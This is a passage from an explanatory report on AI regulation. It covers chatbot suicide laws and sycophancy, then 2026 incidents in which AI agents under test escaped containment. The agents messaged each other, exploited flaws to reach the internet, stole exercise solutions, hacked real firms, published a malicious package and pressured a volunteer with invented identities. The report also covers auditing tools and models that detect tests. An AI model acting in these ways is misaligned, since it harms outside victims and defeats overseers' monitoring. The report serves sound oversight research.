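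The evidence for benefits has the same limits. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% (about 30 people) said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide, but the survey had no control group. In a randomised trial described in *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026), an AI tool helped 300 volunteers on a peer-support site write replies that were 19.6% more empathetic, but humans were still providing the support. Chatbots are also available at night and to people who cannot afford a therapist. In the United States, 40% of teenagers with major depression received no treatment in 2023, according to Mills Rodrigo. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that strict rules could take this help away and drive people to places with less support.

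A chatbot could prevent more suicides than it contributes to and still have a fault worth correcting. Medicines regulators routinely handle the same problem in drugs by adding a warning or restricting a drug's use while leaving it on sale.

### Laws on suicide and companionship

American states have acted without waiting for better evidence. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI, according to DLA Piper. California's SB 243, signed that October, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to refer users to crisis services. Operators must also remind children every three hours to take a break, and report each year how many crisis referrals they make. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) describes a similar New York law on disclosure and suicide protocols. The Future of Privacy Forum's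 *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states during the 2026 sessions.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for AI that imitates human personality. The draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user spoke of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or another designated person.

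California's reporting rule will produce numbers that are hard to interpret. If a company's referrals double in a year, its users may be in more distress, or its software may have become better at recognising distress. The rule would be more useful if companies also had to report how many users they had and how often their software missed a known case.

A more basic objection is that some of these laws require a detection method that does not exist. Nearly a dozen states require chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, and several specify "evidence-based methods". Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, writes that the Future of Privacy Forum knows of no highly accurate or universally validated method outside clinical settings. Chatbots respond fairly well when someone states an intention outright, but often miss vaguer remarks. In one test, someone mentioned wondering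 about death lately, and the chatbot treated the remark as a philosophical question. Detection also requires companies to analyse and keep intimate conversations, which privacy laws discourage.

Even an accurate detector of suicidal planning would raise many false alarms, because conversations that show signs of it are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show such signs in a given week. Suppose that software catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about 12% of its alarms would be right. Across 800 million users, it would raise about eight million false alarms a week.

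The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. Showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it does little harm, so the objection is weak against most of the American laws. It is much stronger against the Chinese proposal if providers apply that proposal to vague signs of distress, because a stranger could then read the conversation and telephone the user's family over a false alarm.

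### The comparison with social media

Supporters of regulation often say that governments waited too long to regulate social media. Prinstein (2025), a psychologist, told the US Senate that it must not repeat those mistakes by letting companies experiment on children with chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues instead that legislators are copying age checks, bans and time limits that did not work for social media. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, prefers parental controls and more research, but supports crisis referrals for children.

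The criticism of time limits is reasonable. Time limits rest on the assumption that the amount of use causes the harm. The main evidence for this is the OpenAI and MIT finding on heavy users, though the causation may run the other way. Mathias Habib's family say he had shown no pattern of excessive use before the conversations they blame. But parental controls also depend on good information. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (2026) describes a Texas boy whose parents had blocked every app rated above 12+. Character.AI was rated 12+, so he could download it, and his mother later sued the company.

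Chatbots are also easier to regulate than social networks in one respect, because the company trains the model that writes the replies and can change it for everyone at once, while most of what people see on a social network comes from other users. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in about a day. Laws could therefore address the replies themselves, and some bills try to. One in New York would ban chatbots whose replies put flattery first, and one in California would ban "excessively sycophantic" ones. But the European code's category of manipulation concerns large populations and important decision-makers, so it is less suited to a chatbot that flatters one person at a time.

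Ambrose calls sycophancy a scapegoat, arguing that users prefer it and that nobody can define it, since one person may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another fawning. Users do prefer it, but that proves little. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In their longer trial, people who had a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives. OpenAI had also relied on users' preferences when it released the GPT-4o update.

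The second point is only partly right, because people can recognise sycophancy fairly reliably. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) tests a questionnaire that measures uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement. Participants rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic so much higher than ones designed not to be that a random rating of the first kind would exceed a random rating of the second about 95% of the time. However, the researchers had deliberately made the two kinds very different. A court applying the Californian bill would have to judge the many products in between, and the bill's word "excessively" sets no threshold.

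## AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, had reached the internet during hacking exercises and broken into the systems of real organisations. This harm came from tests that are meant to take place before a release, whereas OpenAI's sycophantic update could harm people only once they were using it. The European Commission is questioning both companies, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to a model that is still being tested.

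### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. The company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It did not know who was responsible and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

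Five days later OpenAI announced that its models had done it. The company had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. It uses such tests to help decide what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet.

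OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how agents working on separate exercises found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet through flaws in OpenAI's own systems, and searched for answers to exercises they could not solve. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions.

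The test included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had solved before the break-in. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed, so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved exercise as any other. The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Most had already found the right answer by cheating, but some had read online that the grading software also checked how they found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

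OpenAI had some warning before the break-in. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message system, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, which OpenAI rebuilt before resuming the tests. The leaders who dealt with the crash did not know about the message system or understand its importance. OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate after studying the incident in detail.

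A security alert finally led staff to the agents on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was behind the break-in when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face already had.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which its Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told these models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out.

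One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed and ran within about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The earliest of these runs took place in April. By late July, the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything, so a regulator that relied on victims' reports would have missed both cases. Anthropic might have missed them too, because it generally checked only a sample of its test records. If it had checked a random 10% (an invented figure), the chance that the sample contained none of the six runs would have been 0.9⁶, or 53%. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress argues that Anthropic's account gives no reason to think its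 own systems would ever have caught the incidents. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for the same fault, which is much how aviation's reporting system is meant to work.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It later revised that view in a fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. When researchers reran parts of the software-package case with clearer signs that the model was on the real internet, it usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Closing an internet connection is easy, but the tendency to explain away evidence could cause harm in other settings, although Anthropic thinks this unlikely in ordinary use.

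The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, had similar trouble after deliberately giving agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a software volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

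### A listed harm from an unexpected source

The EU's code of practice already listed loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks among the four risks that developers must assess. But most assessors had concentrated on people misusing a released model. They saw testing mainly as a way to discover dangers and overlooked how it could cause them.

Some specialists had pointed out this pathway. In January 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a model can be dangerous before its public release. OpenAI had itself seen a small example, described in its September 2024 safety report on its o1 model. The target in a hacking exercise failed to start, and the model used a fault in the test system to get the answer anyway. Nobody was harmed, but much as in the 2026 incidents, the model could not solve the exercise as intended and there was a gap in the containment.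 The ignorance of this pathway was therefore mostly institutional, although nobody at OpenAI could have known in advance which software flaws the agents would find.

The companies' own rules covered the danger only in part. OpenAI's 2025 framework for severe risks required safeguards during development only for models at its highest level of capability, and before deployment for models one level below. Anthropic had spent the spring of 2026 strengthening its security and checking its training environments for tasks that reward cheating, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work did not cover evaluations.

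### Whether the AI Act covers a test

Most AI rules take effect when a company releases a model or puts a product on the market. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this exception applies to a model that escapes from a closed test.

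The scientific exemption looks like the weaker defence, because OpenAI is a commercial developer that uses its research to build products and would struggle to show that science was the only purpose. Its case is helped by the fact that the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype it never intended to release.

The testing exemption is harder to overcome. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. That describes a planned trial, such as trying out recruitment software on real applicants, and nobody at OpenAI planned a trial on Hugging Face. A court could still decide that the exception for real-world testing exists to protect outsiders from experiments, and that they need this protection most when a company loses control of an experiment.

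The Commission has suggested two other routes. It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Later, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Neither reading fits the Act's wording well. Under the Act, a company makes a model available by supplying it for distribution or use, and OpenAI did not supply its prototype to Hugging Face. The official's reading would also mean the Act required nothing of a developer until its containment had failed.

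A better argument relies on duties the companies already have. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument could work for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that played a smaller part in the break-in and was apparently already on sale. It is less convincing for the prototype, because OpenAI never offered that model to anyone in the EU.

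Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify the exemption and says the law would need updating if the exemption is that broad. Amending the Act would take longer than interpreting it generously, but would be much less likely to fail in court.

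Even if the Act applies, its penalties fit these events badly. The Commission could restrict a model's sale, but that would have no effect on a prototype that isn't for sale, so fines are the main threat. The companies may also have a defence based on timing. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the AI Office could not enforce the duties until August, after the break-ins.

### The Commission's inquiries

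Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents privately before announcing them (The Indian Express). In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Only about ten received questions about safety, while the other requests concerned copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

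By early September the Commission also had a report from OpenAI on an earlier incident. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* describes how OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. OpenAI may have filed the report only as a precaution, so the filing does not prove that the company accepts the Act's authority over testing. But the victim in this case was inside the EU, whereas Hugging Face is an American company.

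In October the Commission disclosed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that it did so after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies.

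### Rules for the experiment itself

Some other fields regulate experiments as well as products. A drug company needs permission before it first tests a new medicine on volunteers. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before it holds the most dangerous pathogens. Inspectors visit the laboratory, and it must report any release immediately. Under a similar system for AI, a developer would have to show that its containment worked before it tested a highly capable model, even if it did not plan to sell the model.

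Dangerous material can escape even from a licensed laboratory. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright laboratory site in southern England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The environment department had licensed the site and was also one of its main customers, so its roles conflicted, much as the agriculture ministry's had during the BSE epidemic. The government later moved the regulation of such laboratories to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator.

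The comparison with biology is also weak in two ways. OpenAI's agents searched for faults in their containment, which a virus does not do, and used flaws unknown to the software's makers. Biologists also usually know roughly how dangerous a pathogen is before they choose a containment level, whereas developers run hacking tests partly to find out how dangerous a model is. Developers would therefore have to choose the containment before they had the result, presumably by assuming the worst.

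These agents were easier to contain than an escaped virus. A virus can multiply outside the laboratory, but the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by ending the tests. Ending the tests would not stop an agent that had copied its model elsewhere.

One company's search covered 141,006 runs, so a regulator could not approve every AI experiment and would have to license the facility or the test environment. It would also have to avoid slowing safety tests so much that companies ran fewer of them. AISI's tests would need the same rules, since its agents caused one of the incidents.

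### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security. In August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and testing where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible.

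Anthropic temporarily paused its hacking tests and built software that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a human. Outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual safeguards must now commit to precautions. For example, they should check before each test that the environment is sealed and that the exercise has a solution. They should also tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may be wrong.

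These measures address the causes that the companies found, but they are voluntary and the companies can relax them. Outside scrutiny also depends on the companies' consent, whereas air accident investigators have a legal right to wide access to records and staff. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI incident, and METR has an agreement with Anthropic that gives it such access for an initial eight weeks.

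Anthropic's own checks suggest that its models have improved but still need containment. In a simulation based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic's new blocking software reliably catches such behaviour. But a separate monitor, which reviews models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the malicious package because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated.

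Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed a problem this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and that could not be solved within the permitted limits. It has now added such an exercise, and says its tests probably have other gaps.

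## Testing AI models for harms that are on no list

Anthropic could add the missing exercise because it had learned from the break-ins what to test. Looking for a harm that nobody has encountered is harder. In *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, the sociologists White and Lidskog (2021) describe three limits on what anyone can know about AI. Developers cannot find out everything about a model's behaviour before deployment, because testing takes time and money and nobody can directly read what a trained neural network has learned. Research that answers one question usually uncovers new gaps in knowledge. Finally, there are some surprises that nobody can anticipate, even if they are easy to explain afterwards.

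In one of their examples, a student trained a program to pick out photographs of animals. The program turned out to rely on blurred backgrounds, which photographers use to make an animal stand out. It would probably have done well in tests on more photographs of the same kind.

White and Lidskog reviewed existing research and measured nothing themselves, so a regulator cannot tell from the limits they describe how much a good search could find. Other researchers have since begun to measure this.

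### What a benchmark can count

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Its designers have to identify a harm before they can write a rule for scoring it, so a benchmark can show how common a known failure is but will rarely reveal a new one.

Even when a harm has been named, a test may be too small to detect it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of tests and found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. By the 3/n rule used in drug trials, a model that answers 1,000 questions without a failure could still fail in three of every 1,000 similar conversations.

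Researchers can learn more from a small test by extrapolating. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each question in a small set is to produce a particular bad behaviour, then uses the riskiest ones to predict how risky the worst questions in a larger set would be. Forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. But the researchers still had to specify which behaviour to forecast.

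### Outside experts and automated auditors

In red teaming, people try to make a model misbehave. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that the term now covers a wide range of practices, some close to benchmarks, and that researchers disagree about what it can show. Red teaming is most likely to find an unnamed harm when outside experts test a model without a script, because a nurse or a fraud investigator will try things that would not occur to an engineer.

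However, experts can hold only a limited number of conversations. Suppose 50 of them hold 200 each, and a failure occurs in one ordinary conversation in 100,000. If they used the model as ordinary people do, they would have about a 10% chance of seeing the failure at least once. They improve their chances by testing where failures seem likely, which requires some idea of what they are looking for. They also have to persuade the developer that a vague impression matters. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt "off" failed to do this.

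Automated auditing makes the conversations much cheaper. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool that uses three models:

1. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. One asks for a user who suspects a doctor of poisoning them.
2. An auditor model acts out the situation with the target, the model under test. It plays the user, invents documents and software tools, and can go back and try another approach.
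3. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 scales. Most concern particular behaviours, but one is a deliberate catch-all for anything worrying.
4. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most interesting scores and revises the seeds.

Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. This produced 555 transcripts for each target, or 7,770 in all, far more than a small team could read closely. Some models deceived users, and some reported wrongdoing at a fictional employer to outsiders without being asked. Researchers then varied the details of the whistleblowing scenarios and found that models sometimes reported the company even when it was only dumping clean water into the ocean.

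Petri can therefore find an unlisted behaviour, but mainly in situations someone has thought of. In October 2025 Anthropic said models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Petri's judge could also miss subtle failures. Models have improved since, but neither Anthropic's people nor its software identified the missing exercise before the break-ins.

The choice of scenario writers therefore matters. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, cite research showing that technical researchers tend to foresee a narrow range of harms, mostly from system errors. They recommend involving other specialists and the people a system will affect. In their example, a government agency gives veterans a chatbot to use while they wait for a counsellor, and officials later cite its popularity to justify cutting in-person services. A veteran might well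 predict that harm, which no simulated conversation with the chatbot would reveal.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri for a broad search. They imagined workplaces where an AI agent could do damage, simulated them, and read the transcripts themselves. They report four kinds of failure, including secretly sabotaging a research project and helping to conceal fraud. They warn against using their figures to rank models, because they tailored scenarios to the models they were working with, and another model might fail in a version they never tried. They also ran each scenario only 20 times per model, so a model that never failed could still have a failure rate of up to about 14% in that scenario.

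*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that an audit's results can also depend on the background information researchers give the auditor.

### Searching for a planted flaw

A search that finds five problems might have found all of them or only a tenth. Researchers can measure how good a search method is by training a flaw into a model and checking whether testers using the method find it.

In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, four teams had up to three days to discover a model's hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. An outside evaluator who can only send a model messages also lacks that access.

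*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale with an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users or favouring a particular country, and trained the models not to admit to it. The agent questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 30.9% when it could also read the results of Petri's standard seeds. With the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the tested model to continue, one was right in 58% of runs.

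The agent found some flaws much more often than others, so ten attempts would probably find fewer than the 99% expected if each attempt had an independent 35.5% chance of success. With chat alone, it identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Using different methods may therefore help more than repeating one.

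These rates are probably too optimistic for unknown harms, because the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. A real auditor may be examining a model with no serious flaw, or with several. A stronger agent might do better, though, since this one was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The best tool worked well mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. Its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest targets, which had learned from examples and been trained more thoroughly not to confess.

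### Patterns in real conversations

Once a model is in use, its developer can study what people do with it. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this, one aim of which is to discover "unknown unknowns". Clio takes a sample of conversations and has a model note features of each, such as its topic and language, without personal details. Software groups similar conversations, and a model summarises each group. Staff browse the summaries without reading the conversations, and they don't need to decide in advance what to search for. Anthropic said in 2024 that Clio had exposed a network of accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

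The privacy protection can hide rare harms. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Clio discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, because a summary of a few could identify someone. With that threshold, a harm that appeared in 40 of a million sampled conversations would be missing from the results. A harm might also never form a group of its own. Conversations in which people are becoming deluded could be scattered among groups on physics, religion and relationships, much as a new syndrome can go unnoticed in a drug database when its cases are recorded under several existing codes.

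### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Testers cannot count failures they have not seen, but they can estimate how often such failures would turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives the formula:

chance that the next test shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of tests

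Suppose testers run 400 conversations. Most go well, and the rest show various types of failure, and 12 of those types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next conversation will show a new type of failure is 12/400, or 3%.

This is because 12 of the 400 tests showed a type of failure that appeared in no other test. Each of those 12 results would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 399. A 401st test is in much the same position as any of the 400, so its chance of showing a new type of failure is also about 12 in 400, or 3%. If a million conversations a day resembled the tests, roughly 30,000 of them would show a type of failure that the testers had never seen.

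The method works well in fuzzing, where software feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see if any make it crash. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies it to a program that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 routes through the program had occurred only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new route was about seven in a million. After another 12 hours, the chance was below one in a million, and a tester could reasonably have stopped.

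With only 400 tests, the estimate is much rougher. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a formula that guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the estimate is within about 26 percentage points of the truth. That is a worst case, and the error here would probably be one or two points. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point at the same confidence would take about 257,000 tests.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using the estimate to decide when software is ready for release. The paper describes the estimate as cautious because it is slightly too high on average. But in a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 user encounters, it was at least as high as the true probability only 53% of the time. It also ignores severity, so a spelling mistake counts as much as encouragement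 to commit suicide.

They insist that the tests must be real encounters with users, and AI tests seldom are. Suppose 90% of the tests are short conversations, with a 1% chance of an unseen type of failure, and 10% are long ones, with a 21% chance. In real use, half the conversations are long. (All these figures are invented.) The chance of meeting an unseen type is then:

in the tests: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%

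in real use: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 21% = 11%

The testers would correctly estimate 3%, but users would encounter new failures almost four times as often. Petri's seeds are even less like a random sample of use, because researchers write them to provoke trouble. At best, applying the formula to Petri's results would predict what another seed by the same researchers would reveal.

The estimate is also unreliable if graders don't recognise failures. A crash in fuzzing is obvious, but a flattering reply can look like a good one, and a grader who passes it adds nothing to the count of types seen once. If graders noticed only a quarter of the types that occurred once, the true count would be 48 instead of 12, and the estimate should have been 12%. If they noticed none, the estimate would be zero.

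The estimate also depends on how the analyst defines types of failure. Suppose the analyst groups the 12 rare failures into three broader types, each seen four times. No type then appears exactly once, so the estimate falls from 3% to zero, although the model has not changed.

### How well risk lists match recorded incidents

The largest list of AI risks is MIT's *The AI risk repository* (Slattery et al., 2024). It now contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists, up from 777 risks from 43 lists, the count given in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025). Most of the risks fit into 24 categories, and many are the same danger in different words.

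One way to test such a list is to compare it with harms that have occurred. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mainly from news reports, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that nobody has applied any one classification to the whole database, so the share of its incidents that any such list covers is unknown.

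Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared 869 of the incidents with an earlier version of MIT's list and with the risks that developers describe when they publish models on Hugging Face. Developers had often written nothing. Of 64,116 model descriptions with a section on risks, about 53,000 still contained the blank template. The rest gave these shares for four of the seven main categories:

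| Category | Recorded harms | Researchers' risks | Developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | Under 2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | 0.6% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that experts neglect fraud and manipulation. This seems right for developers, but the gap is smaller for researchers, and the share of a list that concerns fraud is a poor measure of how seriously its writers take fraud. The comparison also cannot show whether a category is missing, because a language model sorted every incident into existing categories.

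Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, were better placed to find a harm missing from existing lists. Two of them read 499 incidents by hand and added categories where needed. Only one of the resulting 41 harms was new to the literature they had reviewed, and they called it overburdening ecosystems. Several magazines had closed their submission pages because AI-written stories were overwhelming the editors. Clio would have had trouble spotting this, since each conversation would have looked like an ordinary request for help with a story. As in this case, most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the AI system.

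One new harm in 41 suggests that the existing lists cover recorded incidents well. However, an incident enters a database only after somebody has recognised it as a harm, and usually after a journalist has reported it. The databases define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss damage that builds up slowly. That may be why overreliance makes up only 2% of recorded harms even though, by OpenAI's estimate, many users are unusually attached to ChatGPT.

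Incident records are more useful if their keepers mark the cases that fit no existing category. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) does this for AI agents, and its records can also show which kinds of incident a set of tests leaves out.

Surveys of experts have the same weakness as the lists they use. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate MIT's 24 categories over three rounds, showing them one another's answers between rounds. The experts gave 18 of the categories at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. These ratings can help a government divide its budget among known risks, but the experts could not rate a risk that was not on the list.

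A risk can be on the list without the assessment having a suitable way to rate its severity. One of the 24 categories was the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale included harm to AI systems or animals. The organisers told the experts to adapt the column on human rights. Many found this difficult, and the organisers left the category out of their main chart.

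### Government institutes and the gap between tests and use

Government testers also concentrate on named harms. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation works mainly on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Britain's AISI covers these as well as loss of control, the strength of developers' safeguards, and some effects on society such as emotional reliance. It has also adopted more open-ended tools. Anthropic reports that AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to a non-profit, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists AISI's red team as a development partner.

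This widens the search within a category of harm more than it adds new categories. An institute that used Petri to look for sabotage could notice an unexpected kind of sabotage, but would be unlikely to notice a chatbot damaging a lonely user's friendships.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict what happens in use, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Every method that relies on simulated conversations, including the Good–Turing estimate, would fail on a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

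Developers are trying to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 70 new seeds, rewritten versions of the old ones, and a filter that makes the auditor redo anything implausible. The filter and the rewriting together roughly halved how often Claude models mentioned being tested, though a model could detect a test without mentioning it. The newest version can also run tests with the real product's instructions and surrounding software.

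Realism also has a drawback. In the rewritten scenarios, the opportunity to misbehave came later and was surrounded by routine material, as it might be in a real office. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that some of the models had overlooked the opportunity.

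## Whether to delay deployment or learn from it

Tests before release miss some harms, so a regulator has to decide whether to allow a product anyway. The regulator may learn nothing by delaying if the remaining harms appear only in use, but may learn of them too late by allowing the product if they can't be undone. CFCs posed both problems. No test on guinea pigs would have revealed the danger to ozone, and by the time scientists measured the loss, the CFCs already in the air would stay there for decades.

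### Two economic models

Two recent models of AI adoption give nearly opposite advice, because their authors make different assumptions about where knowledge of harm comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Society learns simply by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one, however few sectors use the technology. If μ₀ is the initial probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the probability after t quiet years is:

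μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

In their numerical example μ₀ is 20% and λ is 5%, so a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the technology when:

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × L

Here η, set at one half, is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the loss it would then suffer. Sectors that could do little damage should adopt early and dangerous ones late. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8% a year.

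A better technology spreads more slowly in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because they assume its damage grows with its capabilities. They discount future losses by 4% a year, barely more than the 3.8% growth rate. For a sector that cannot escape the worst damage they consider, the discounted net loss is about 290 times its current yearly output at the slower growth rate and 2,000 times at the faster one. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on the two assumed rates being almost equal. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement should speed up adoption.

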